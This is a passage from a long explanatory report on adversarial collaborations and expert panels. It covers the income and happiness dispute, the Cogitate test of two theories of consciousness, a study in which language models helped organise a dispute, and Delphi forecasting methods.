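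Kahneman and Deaton had used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had felt happy or worried for much of it. Matthew Killingsworth had sent prompts to the phones of 33,391 employed adults, typically three times a day, asking them to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". He collected about 1.7 million reports.

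In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), written with Mellers, the two opponents, Killingsworth and Kahneman, began by agreeing that both their studies had tried to measure the same thing and that Killingsworth's method was better. Kahneman accepted that average happiness keeps rising with income, and Killingsworth accepted that the levelling off was a robust finding that a good enough study should reproduce. Both patterns should therefore appear in Killingsworth's data. They hypothesized that happiness levels off only among an unhappy minority.

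To test this, they ranked the people in each income band from least to most happy and looked at how happiness at each rank changed from one band to the next. The threshold that Kahneman and Deaton had found was close to $100,000 in inflation-adjusted dollars, so the researchers compared how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income below and above that figure.

| Position within income band | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
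|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Among the least happy 15%, happiness rose with income up to $100,000, but any rise beyond that was too small to distinguish from zero. In the middle of the ranking, happiness kept rising at about the same rate. At the 85th percentile, it rose faster above $100,000 than below, which the researchers had not expected. The flattening at the bottom and the faster rise near the top partly offset each other in the average, so Killingsworth had seen a straight line.

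The researchers also worked out how each side had gone wrong. High earners gave the happy answer to Gallup's positive questions 89% of the time, so those questions could hardly distinguish contented people from very happy ones. The researchers compare this to a test that can identify dementia in elderly people but can't rank the healthy ones by mental sharpness, because almost all of them pass. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness but described it as happiness. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, as most researchers in his field would have done.

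All these differences are small. On a 100-point scale, median happiness was about five points higher at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. In the 2010 study, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache.

This dispute was easier to resolve than the one about Linda, mainly because both findings could be true. Neither man had to give up his result, only the claim that it described everyone. They also had a large existing data set that both trusted, so they could not disagree about how to collect it. They had predicted where the levelling off should appear, among the least happy and at incomes near $100,000, so they could not count a bend somewhere else as a success. Part of the disagreement was about whether "happiness" was the right word for what Gallup's questions measured. The researchers add that they were lucky, because social scientists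 can't normally expect two studies to match so closely.

Deaton took no part, and a note in the paper warns readers not to assume that he endorses its conclusions.

Other researchers soon questioned the shared account. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the three had taken the $100,000 threshold from the older study rather than estimating it from the new data. They fitted separate lines below and above it without requiring the lines to meet. Taken literally, the lines imply that the least happy people suddenly become happier at $100,000, which makes little sense. When Arslan estimated the curve's shape from the data, a straight line fit about as well as a bent one. Any levelling off came after $200,000, where the data included few people. Bennedsen (2024), in a response also called *Income and emotional well-being*, argued for a plateau at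 around $200,000 too.

Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, point out that the joint analysis can't show that money causes the difference in happiness, because it didn't adjust for other ways in which rich and poor people differ. "The least happy 15%" are also whoever ranks lowest in each income band, not a fixed group, and someone who got a large raise might move up or down the ranking. The data therefore don't show what more money would do for a particular unhappy person.

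Kahneman and Killingsworth resolved their disagreement, in the sense that they came to hold the same view for reasons both accepted. It is less certain that their shared view is accurate. The usual argument for these collaborations, which Mayo quotes in *Severity and adversarial collaborations*, is that rivals are strongly motivated to test each other's predictions severely. That motive weakens once they find an account in which both were nearly right. An arbiter helps with the points on which they differ, but someone else may have to look for mistakes in what they agree on.

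### A dispute that language models helped to organise

In 2022 Rasha Kardosh and colleagues reported that people shown a display of faces overestimate the share from whichever ethnic group is in the minority. White Americans did this more when the minority faces were Black than when they were white. Kardosh's team concluded that knowing who is a minority in society increases the effect.

Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues, in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, objected that the faces appeared on a white background, against which dark and light faces are not equally easy to pick out. They reran the experiment with white and black backgrounds, and the extra effect depended on the background. Plain dark and light grey discs, which have no social meaning, produced a similar pattern. Kardosh, Sklar and Hassin (2022) defended a partly social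 explanation in *Reply to Gayet et al*, published in the same issue of the journal.

Such exchanges often end there, but in June 2026 the two camps published a joint study with Mellers and others. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to extract and organise each side's claims, find the central disagreements and draft experiments. The researchers then refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments, which varied both which ethnic group was the minority in the display and which was the minority where the participants lived.

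That design addresses the objection about contrast, because if dark faces are simply easier to see on a white background, they should be easier for all participants to see, regardless of who their neighbours are. Participants again overestimated the size of the minority in the display, and by more when the same group was a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw these results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

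The researchers did not compare their approach with an adversarial collaboration without AI, or with any other way of handling a dispute, so nobody can tell how much the language models contributed. The opponents might have thought of the same experiments without AI, and the results might have changed their views just as much. The researchers suggest that an AI tool can make the process seem fairer and easier to join. That is plausible for people who don't trust each other, but it hasn't been tested.

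### Agreement on the numbers but not on their meaning

Political psychologists have long argued about who is most reluctant to change their mind. Some say conservatives are, some say the left and right are equally stubborn, and others say people at both extremes are more stubborn than moderates. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each position. A moderator who had not published in support of any of them analysed the data.

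The opponents first had to agree on what rigidity is. They listed 44 ways researchers had measured it and dropped any that at least one of them considered flawed, biased or not a measure of rigidity. The only measure left was how far people change a belief when they read evidence. They then tested possible claims and sources on about 2,000 people to pick a set that favoured neither side. Some participants would read, for instance, that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and others that state economies do better under Republican governors.

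Across two studies, 6,181 Americans rated how accurate such claims were on a scale from 0 to 100, read about supporting research, and rated them again. On every topic, more than half raised their rating, much as Guess and Coppock's results would suggest. In the first study, liberals moved 20.4 points on average and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives moved 12.8. In the combined data, people who were one standard deviation more conservative moved at most about one point less, and people who were one standard deviation more extreme moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less.

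Differences this small count against the claim that conservatives, or extremists, are far more rigid than other people. They don't quite support the claim that left and right are the same either, because conservatives did move slightly less in both studies. All the researchers accepted the size and direction of the effects. But they acknowledged that both sides could feel vindicated, since people who think conservatives are more rigid could point to the consistent direction, and people who think left and right are the same could point to sizes close to zero.

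They had left room for this on purpose. Under the 2001 protocol, opponents should say in advance which results would change their minds, but this team did not set a minimum difference that would count as meaningful. They thought any cut-off would be arbitrary and preferred to weigh the results together afterwards. A cut-off might have produced a clearer verdict, though perhaps they would never have agreed on one. Dropping 43 of the 44 measures left a test that everyone on the team considered fair, but a critic who prefers one of the dropped measures can say that they tested something else. The researchers limit their conclusions to the measure they used, and recommend asking when and where politics makes people rigid rather than who is more rigid.

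### What the participants say

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 people from 18 projects. The 29 who replied had worked on 13 of the projects, mostly as opponents and in three cases as arbiters. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their views, about ten (34%) reported some change, seven (24%) reported none, and twelve (41%) gave answers the researchers classed as complicated.

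The complicated answers are hard to interpret. One person objected that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science. Others said that both theories had evolved a little, or that they now knew when their own intuition held and when their opponent's did.

Nobody said the results favoured their opponent's view more than their own. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved towards them, and five people thought their opponent had not moved far enough. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted a thorough defeat. Their possible explanations are that clear victories are rare, that people are biased in their own favour even under strict rules, and that those whose theories did well were more willing to answer. One arbiter thought the results so far had not justified a complete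 change of mind, because they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating.

These are people's own recollections, and Kahneman's story about Treisman gives a reason to distrust them. Someone who has found a way to reconcile a bad result with their theory will sincerely report that the result did not count against it. To measure belief updating properly, researchers would have to record each person's confidence before and after the study, as Isch and colleagues recommend.

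The survey probably makes the method look more agreeable than it is, because every respondent came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to one. The researchers had found one project whose members gave up on a joint paper and published separately, but nobody from an abandoned project replied. Other projects may have collapsed without a public trace. Most respondents reported little or no conflict, nobody rated the resulting work below their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only under the right conditions. Tetlock and Clark are also keen users of the method, and both worked on the rigidity study and the one on minority faces.

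### Do scientists change their minds?

Kahneman concluded that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters." He cited experiments by Lee Ross, one of the psychologists behind the 1979 death penalty study. People guessed which of several suicide notes were genuine, and those told they had done well rated themselves as more empathetic. The researchers then told them that the feedback meant nothing because of a mix-up, but their new self-image remained.

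Kahneman also offered himself as an example. A chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relied on studies of priming, such as one in which people led to think about old age walked more slowly. After other researchers discredited much of that work, he publicly retracted the chapter. Yet he could not think of any important opinion he had changed as a result.

But Kahneman had changed his mind about the studies, which contradicts his slogan. In the 2023 paper he also agreed that he and Deaton had overstated their finding, and Killingsworth agreed that he had missed a pattern in his own data. In the dispute about minority faces, the two camps' levels of confidence moved closer together, and about a third of the people in the survey said they had updated their views to some extent. So scientists do revise particular claims, at least when a study they helped to design bears directly on them.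 The evidence that they give up broader theories is much weaker. None of these projects clearly led anyone to do so, and opponents who expected to lose might never have agreed to take part.

Kahneman thought broader views rest partly on taste. He noticed that he took a challenge seriously only if it came from the kind of experiment he liked, with simple, natural situations and a separate group of people for each condition. A rival with different tastes will give the same result a different weight. In terms of Bayes's rule, the two disagree about the likelihood ratio, so more results of the same kind need not lead them to agree.

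Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), a sceptical blog post, complains that such projects are rare, do not overcome bias and often end with agreement only that "more research is needed." They are rare, as Isch and colleagues found only 18 projects to contact. The complaint about indecisive results fits the study of Linda and, to some extent, the one on rigidity. By the time of the lecture, Kahneman had taken part in three experimental collaborations, and he admitted that all of them had produced messy results, with wrong predictions on both sides. This disappointed him at first, but he came to think it was a good outcome. Researchers who work alone tend to choose experiments that will support their views, often without noticing, while an opponent pushes for ones that might contradict them.

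On this view, these studies mainly help other scientists, who can see which theory keeps needing repairs even if its author can't. That doesn't resolve the original disagreement, but it may stop the next generation from inheriting it. Kahneman said that priming researchers never conceded, but graduate students learned not to stake their careers on priming. Larger projects have since applied the method to theories of consciousness and, as *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes, to forecasts about AI. The consciousness researchers had to promise to take unwelcome results seriously, and Kahneman predicted that they would break the promise.

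The collaboration Kahneman found most satisfying was with Gary Klein, and it involved no new experiment. Klein admired the intuition of experts, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its failures. Over six or seven years, they agreed on three conditions under which people should trust an expert's intuition, and became close friends. But their attitudes toward experts didn't change, and they still laughed at different stories. Klein liked the ones in which bureaucratic rules cause a stupid mistake, and Kahneman preferred the ones about a smug expert who had got something badly wrong.

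## The joint test of two theories of consciousness

Kahneman advised Cogitate, a joint test of two theories of consciousness, and expected its researchers to break their promise. The project began with a meeting in Seattle in 2018, and its main results appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Cogitate's opponents had each spent many years developing a theory of how the brain produces experience, so they had much more to lose than most of the opponents in the previous section, who disagreed about a particular finding.

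### The two theories

The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene is a leading proponent of global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that the brain handles much information unconsciously, in specialised circuits that work side by side. Information becomes conscious when a widespread network, which depends especially on the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, amplifies it and broadcasts it to the other circuits. The broadcast starts with a sudden burst of activity called ignition, about a quarter of a second after a picture appears. The network needs to update only when something changes, so a picture on a screen should cause one burst when it appears and another when it vanishes. In between, the network can fall quiet while the person still sees the picture.

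Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts from experience and works back to the brain. It identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects inside a network of neurons. A quantity, phi, measures how much the whole network influences itself in ways that its separate parts do not. Nobody can calculate phi for a human brain, but Tononi and his colleagues expect it to be highest towards the back, where neurons are connected in dense grids. Since the experience and the structure are supposed to be the same thing, activity at the back of the brain should last as long as the experience does.

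### The experiment

*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. Proponents of both theories helped to design the study and agreed beforehand on the predictions, the criteria for passing and what each outcome would mean. Laboratories with no stake in either theory were to collect and analyse the data. However, the ARC-COGITATE web page lists Melanie Boly both as a proponent of integrated information theory and as a leader of one of the recording sites, so the separation was not quite complete.

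The 256 participants watched a series of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block, participants looked out for two target pictures. When the targets were a face and an object, for example, all the letters were irrelevant to the task. The researchers were most interested in the irrelevant pictures, because people saw them clearly but did not have to respond to them.

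Every method of recording brain activity has a weakness, so the team used three. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (120 people) locates activity well but is slow. Magnetoencephalography (102 people) picks up the brain's magnetic fields quickly but locates their sources less precisely. The other 34 participants were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. These electrodes record quickly and precisely, but only where doctors have put them. For the first two methods, the team used a third of the data to refine its analysis, then ran the final tests on the rest.

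| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex must hold it too | Mainly at the back, and prefrontal signals add nothing |
| When is the activity? | A prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | At the back, for as long as the picture lasts |
| Which areas work together? | Areas that recognise faces or objects link up briefly with the prefrontal cortex | Those areas stay in synchrony with early visual areas |

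### Which predictions held

Both theories passed the test of the first prediction. The researchers trained a program to identify from brain activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object. With recordings from the patients' electrodes, the program was right more than 95% of the time using signals from the back of the brain and about 70% using prefrontal signals, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on pictures that were irrelevant to the task, it could also classify relevant ones, so the prefrontal signal did not merely reflect the task.

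Workspace theory also predicts that the prefrontal cortex registers which way a picture is facing. The program could tell left, right and front views of a face apart about 95% of the time using signals from the back of the brain, compared with 33% for guessing. It did no better than guessing with prefrontal electrodes and reached 35% with prefrontal magnetoencephalography, though even that may have been signal leaking from further back. Participants could presumably see which way a face was turned, so either the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only some of what people experience or the recordings missed the rest. Adding prefrontal signals to those from the back did not improve the program's accuracy. Tononi's side had predicted this, but it also fits workspace theory, in which the network passes information on without adding to it.

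Integrated information theory met the agreed criteria on timing, though the evidence was thin. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. Of the 53 that responded more strongly to faces, only 8 stayed active that long, and most of the others responded only when the face first appeared. The signal for which way a face was turned also faded after half a second, even when the face was still visible.

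Workspace theory's clearest failure was its prediction about the end of the picture. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect it. A looser search found two bursts at one prefrontal electrode, but they came earlier than the theory allows.

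Integrated information theory did worst on the third prediction. The researchers found some synchrony between the areas that recognise pictures and the early visual areas, but it was brief and slower than the rapid "gamma" rhythm predicted by the theory. On the agreed measure, recordings from the patients' electrodes did not support workspace theory either. On a second measure, which the team had not registered as a test, the prefrontal cortex did link up with the recognition areas at about the time workspace theory predicted. The links within the back of the brain were again too brief to fit integrated information theory.

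Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results challenged important parts of both theories. They declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### Where each camp put the fault

A theory rarely predicts an experimental result on its own. Suppose a man is sure that his neighbour is at home, rings her doorbell and gets no answer. She may be out, but the bell may also be broken, or she may be in the shower. His prediction also relied on auxiliary assumptions, the extra claims that connect a belief or theory to something people can observe. When a prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem and Willard Van Orman Quine.

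Nobody knew how to test the mathematical core of either theory directly, so the Cogitate experiment tested proposals about which parts of the brain are responsible for consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that theorists in either camp could change those proposals and keep the core of their theory.

Tononi, Boly and Christof Koch counted the first two predictions as successes. They suggested that the researchers had missed the synchrony because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also complained that the analysts had relaxed the registered rule for choosing electrodes. Ferrante and colleagues agree that coverage was sparse but report that a stricter choice of electrodes gave similar results.

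The complaint about coverage is partly justified. Depending on the comparison, the patients' data were between 1.15 and 4.9 times as probable without such synchrony as with it, and a ratio of 1.15 is very weak evidence. But Tononi's side also proposed that the synchrony might occur at a slower rhythm than they had predicted, which would mean dropping an auxiliary assumption while keeping the theory itself.

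In a lecture at the Collège de France, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) accepted that the prediction about the picture's disappearance "did not work" but denied that it was central to his theory. He thought participants probably noticed each picture, turned their thoughts to something else and paid no attention when it vanished, so there was no new conscious content to broadcast. He also thought the recordings were too coarse to pick up the direction a face was turned from activity in the prefrontal cortex, where studies of single neurons in monkeys had found detailed information about pictures.

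The condition about attention was in place before he saw the results. The 2023 protocol predicts a burst at the end only "if this offset is consciously detected". Ferrante and colleagues thought the change to a blank screen was too obvious for this to matter. They had given a separate group a surprise memory test to check whether people were conscious of the pictures, but remembering a face does not show that someone noticed it disappear.

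Dehaene also objected to the credit the other side received. Visual neurons keep responding to a picture even under general anaesthesia, so he argued that any physiologist would have expected activity at the back of the brain to last as long as the picture. In his view, that result is about equally probable under both theories, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule is close to 1. He added that the experiment had no unseen pictures for comparison, so nobody could tell conscious activity from unconscious activity. Tononi's side would not accept the first point as it stands, because they hold that activity in these areas produces experience only when the network is sufficiently integrated, and that anaesthesia destroys this integration.

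### Testing an auxiliary assumption

Scientists can legitimately protect a theory with a new assumption. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it must be. Observers found Neptune close to that spot. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by assuming another unknown planet. This assumption looked as reasonable as the first until astronomers searched for the planet and never found it. This time the fault lay in Newton's theory.

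Dehaene tested his assumption with Lucia Melloni, one of Cogitate's leaders, and two colleagues. They relied on the well-known finding that people respond late to a second task if it arrives while the mind is still busy with a first. In the test, reported in *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* (2026), participants responded to sounds while pictures appeared and disappeared. They responded more slowly to a sound that came just as a picture appeared, even if the picture was irrelevant to the task. The delay was much smaller and less consistent when the sound came as a picture vanished. The length of the delays also matched how long prefrontal activity had carried information about the pictures in Cogitate's electrode recordings.

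This is roughly what Dehaene expected, so his explanation is more than an excuse. But the delay shows how long a picture occupies a bottleneck in the mind. That is the same as how long someone is conscious of the picture only if consciousness depends on the bottleneck, which Tononi's side denies.

The experiment has uncovered something close to a crux, which is how long people consciously see a picture that stays in front of them. Tononi and his colleagues say that someone looking at the Mona Lisa sees her for as long as they look. Dehaene calls it naive to think that people are always aware of what is in front of them, and suggests that the brief prefrontal burst may match how long the experience lasts. More recordings of the same kind won't settle this, because each side uses its own answer to decide which brain activity to count.

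Dehaene's side also seems to have changed its theory. In the 2023 protocol, the workspace did not have to stay active throughout a long experience. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) write that the workspace actively maintains whatever a person is conscious of for as long as the experience lasts, and that a burst at the end is "not a direct prediction" of the theory. Dehaene did not co-write this protocol, but Lionel Naccache, who helped him develop the theory, did. Under the new version, someone who finds only a brief burst can conclude that the experience was brief. This is a real change in response to evidence, but it also makes the theory harder to refute by showing people a picture that stays on a screen.

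### The second experiment and the animal studies

Cogitate planned a second experiment on people that includes unseen pictures, which Dehaene had complained were lacking. Participants play a demanding video game and miss some of the faces and objects that appear in the background. The game occasionally stops so that participants can report whether they saw one, at least half a second after it appeared. The researchers can therefore compare brain activity for seen and unseen pictures from before participants start to report.

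In a February 2026 lecture, when only the first experiment had been published, Dehaene previewed the results of the second. Researchers had proposed the P3b, a large electrical wave, as a signature of consciousness, partly because of work from his own laboratory. In the new experiment, the P3b appeared only after participants were asked what they had seen. Earlier studies had suggested the same, and Dehaene now says the P3b is not a reliable sign that someone has become conscious of something. He thinks it reflects what people do with a conscious perception afterwards. Melloni and others had argued in 2012 that researchers were confusing conscious perception with what follows it, and Dehaene told his audience that they were "completely right" that reporting adds brain processes that experience doesn't need. He still thinks the prefrontal cortex takes part whenever people are conscious of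 something.

Gibbons and colleagues describe the planned animal studies. The researchers will record from individual neurons in macaques and mice and interfere with the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in the monkeys and light to silence neurons in the mice. Workspace theory predicts that this interference will change how well researchers can identify a picture or sound from activity in the parietal cortex, which is further back in the brain. Integrated information theory predicts that they will still be able to identify it from activity in parietal or sensory areas.

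Interfering with a brain area is a stronger test than observing it, since an area can be active without contributing anything. But the criteria allow both theories to pass if silencing a mouse's prefrontal cortex lowers the mouse's accuracy while leaving it well above chance. The researchers must also assume that the animals are conscious of what they see and hear, much as Cogitate assumed that people were conscious of a picture until it vanished.

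### Failure or success?

The Cogitate team presented the final results of its first experiment at a conference in New York in June 2023. There, Koch gave a bottle of Madeira to David Chalmers, the philosopher who proposed banning disputed words and who also worked on Cogitate. Koch had lost a bet he made with Chalmers in 1998 that scientists would find how the brain produces consciousness within 25 years. He conceded that they had not found this, but not that integrated information theory is wrong.

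A few months later, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected, among other things, that the experiment had not tested the theory's core ideas. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it applies to workspace theory as well. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) is by a researcher who had written about the letter with the neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín. The two thought the charge was unwarranted, but they also criticized how the theory's supporters had defended it.

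After seven years of work and a very large experiment, Cogitate had not persuaded any leading proponent to give up a theory, so by this report's definition the disagreement is unresolved. It would be unreasonable to call the experiment a failure for that reason, because everyone knew beforehand that it could not test either theory's core claims. Both sides did give some ground on smaller points. Dehaene accepted that a registered prediction had failed, and Tononi's side allowed that its prediction might be wrong about the rhythm. Dehaene's change of mind about the P3b was larger, and it followed studies by several laboratories over more than a decade, so the span of a single joint experiment may be too short to see such changes.

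The other verdict is that Cogitate succeeded because it gave people outside the two camps better evidence. Nautilus takes this view and borrows Kahneman's argument that bystanders may change their minds even if the opponents never do. Bystanders have less to defend, and they can see what each side predicted before the results came in. Without the protocol, a reader in 2026 could easily believe that workspace theory had never made a prediction about what happens when a picture disappears. The data are also public, so *Nature*'s readers don't have to rely on either camp's summary. Two further papers, *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* and *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception*, describe the recordings for researchers who want to reanalyse them.

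The evidence is certainly better, but Nautilus reports no measurement of whether it changed the views of neuroscientists who weren't involved in the test. Measuring that would have required asking them how confident they were in each theory before and after the results came out, ideally with a comparison group that had not read the results.

It is also unclear how much the results should change a bystander's mind. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, point out that rival theories often make the same prediction. Some other theories also predict that the prefrontal cortex holds information about what people see, and several predict that the back of the brain does. A shared prediction counts against all the theories that make it if it fails, but doesn't favour one of them over the others if it succeeds. A careful reader could therefore learn a fair amount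 from Cogitate about where and when the brain responds to a picture, but much less about which theory of consciousness to believe.

*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes an experiment by Intrepid, a sister project of Cogitate. It tests whether differences in how neurons are connected distort a person's sense of space even where the neurons are silent. Integrated information theory predicts that they should, which is a more unusual claim than those Cogitate tested. Cogitate also had no agreed formula for combining its mixed results, so each camp could decide which of them mattered most. Intrepid will try to avoid this by combining the results of its experiments in a Bayesian comparison of the theories, using predictions that the proponents have registered.

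## Expert panels that revise their answers in rounds

Hospitals, governments and companies often need an answer sooner than an experiment could give them one, so they ask experts, who disagree. If the experts meet to discuss the question, the answer may depend on who talks most. In a Delphi panel, the experts don't meet. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own, over two or more rounds.

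Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), they wrote that they wanted "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. That phrase combines two aims, convergence and accuracy, which don't always occur together.

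### What the procedure is meant to prevent

Researchers at RAND found that a group's estimate after a discussion was often worse than the median (the middle value) of its members' separate guesses. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) described three problems with meetings. People who talk a lot have more influence, though they don't generally know more. Much of the talk serves participants' interests and does little to solve the problem. People also feel pressure to agree.

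Dalkey cited the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments on that pressure. People in a group took turns saying which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but all except one of them were secretly working for Asch, and on most rounds Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with them about a third of the time. People in these groups gave no reasons for their answers, unlike those in the groups that solved the card problem.

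Delphi has a feature to deal with each of Dalkey's problems:

- Anonymity. Nobody knows which estimate came from the head of the department.
- Controlled feedback. Between rounds the organisers send out only a summary, such as the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers.
- A statistical group answer. The organisers usually report the median of the final round, so nobody has to give in for the group to have an answer.

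A panel can finish with wide disagreement and still produce a usable figure. But some versions of the method put extra pressure on people with unusual views. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes asking panelists whose answers fall outside the middle half of all answers to defend or reconsider them. The other panelists can leave their answers alone, so moving towards the median also saves a panelist work.

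People may follow a majority because they don't want to stand out, or because they think so many others are probably right. Anonymity should weaken the first motive, but it does nothing about the second. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed social psychology research and concluded that both kinds of pressure remain to some degree in Delphi panels and can override a minority with good grounds for its view.

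### Who has to change their answer

Dalkey divided his panellists into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. Suppose the holdouts know more and start closer to the truth. If the swingers move towards the group's average, the average moves towards the holdouts, and so towards the truth. More generally, Bolger and Wright state that a panel gets more accurate only if people further from the truth move more than people close to it, and if the movement is mostly in the right direction.

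An invented example shows what happens when the condition fails. Five engineers estimate how many weeks it will take to repair a lift, and answer 10, 12, 13, 15 and 40. The engineer who said 40 knows that the factory that makes the broken part has a long waiting list. When she sees that the median is 13, she wonders whether she has misunderstood the job and lowers her estimate to 20, while the others keep theirs.

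| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 10, 12, 13, 15, 40 | 10, 12, 13, 15, 20 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 30 | 10 |
| Median | 13 | 13 |
| Mean | 18 | 14 |
| Error of the mean if the repair takes 38 weeks | 20 | 24 |
| Error of the mean if the repair takes 14 weeks | 4 | 0 |

The repair takes 38 weeks. The spread has shrunk by two thirds, but the mean is now further from the truth. The median is 25 weeks too low in both rounds, but it looks much more trustworthy after the second because no answer is now far from it. If the repair had taken 14 weeks, the same change would have been an improvement. The organisers would see identical answers in both cases, so they couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the revision had helped.

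Anonymity is partly responsible, because it hides that the odd estimate came from the person who knows about the factory. The theory also requires people to have some idea of how much they know. Dalkey asked students to rate their competence on each question, and those who rated themselves highly were no more accurate than the whole group. But groups did make smaller errors on questions where their average self-rating was higher.

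### What the experiments found

In 1968 Dalkey's team asked students, mostly from UCLA, questions whose answers they could estimate but were unlikely to know, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Between the first two rounds, the median answer changed on 140 questions, becoming more accurate on 89 and less accurate on 51. When students answered again without feedback, their medians did not improve, so the feedback seems to have helped.

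The holdouts' first answers did tend to be more accurate than the swingers', as the theory requires. But how far people moved depended much more on their distance from the median than on their distance from the truth. Before the feedback, a narrow spread was a fair sign that the median was close to the right answer. After the feedback, the median of a group with the same spread was typically further from the right answer. Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence" had occurred, because the spread had narrowed more than the gain in accuracy justified.

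Conformity can't explain why the medians improved, though. If everyone had just moved closer to the median, or all the way to it, the median would have stayed where it was, as it did in the engineers' example. Some students must have crossed to the other side of it. Dalkey thought the feedback led them to use knowledge they had left out of their first answers, but he couldn't say how.

Dalkey also tried sharing the reasons of students whose answers were far from the median, but accuracy improved no more than it did without the reasons. This is weaker evidence against sharing reasons than it seems, because the students were guessing and their reasons were mostly further opinions. Dalkey noted that none of his experiments had included hard information in the feedback.

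Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, called conventional Delphi unreliable and "scientifically unvalidated". Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, tallied studies that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi panels did better than a simple combination of people's separate answers in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. They showed no consistent advantage over other structured group methods.

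Such a count doesn't measure how large the gains were. Rowe and Wright also warned that laboratory versions of Delphi typically differed a good deal from the original, for instance in how much the panellists knew and what feedback they got. They thought a properly run panel might do better than the experiments suggested. It seems that Delphi usually beats an unstructured meeting, and that agreement among the panellists is a poor measure of how far to trust the result.

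### A majority that is always against you

Studying how panellists influence each other takes many participants. According to Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, a proper comparison of panels of five with panels of nine would need 840 people. To reduce the number needed, they collected answers and reasons from 30 people in advance and showed these to later participants as the views of a group.

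In the main experiment, 252 people recruited online answered ten yes-or-no questions about future events, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country. Each then saw 6 to 18 other answers with reasons, and could revise their own. The researchers always arranged for two thirds of these answers to contradict the participant's.

People rarely changed their answers, revising only slightly more than one in ten even in the conditions with the most change. Changes were most common in the smallest and largest groups, and people who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness changed their answers more often. But changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, and neither group size nor anything else the researchers measured had a detectable effect on accuracy.

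This result is less discouraging for Delphi than it looks, because the study's design made an improvement unlikely. On eight of the ten questions, most people were right to begin with, so most of them then saw an artificial majority for the wrong answer. In a real panel, the majority would have been right on those questions, and following it would have helped. The participants' stubbornness therefore kept them from being misled, but it also kept many who were wrong from correcting themselves. The researchers note that real Delphi panels usually show much more change. They suggest that estimates on a scale may be easier to revise than yes-or-no answers, since people can move part of the way.

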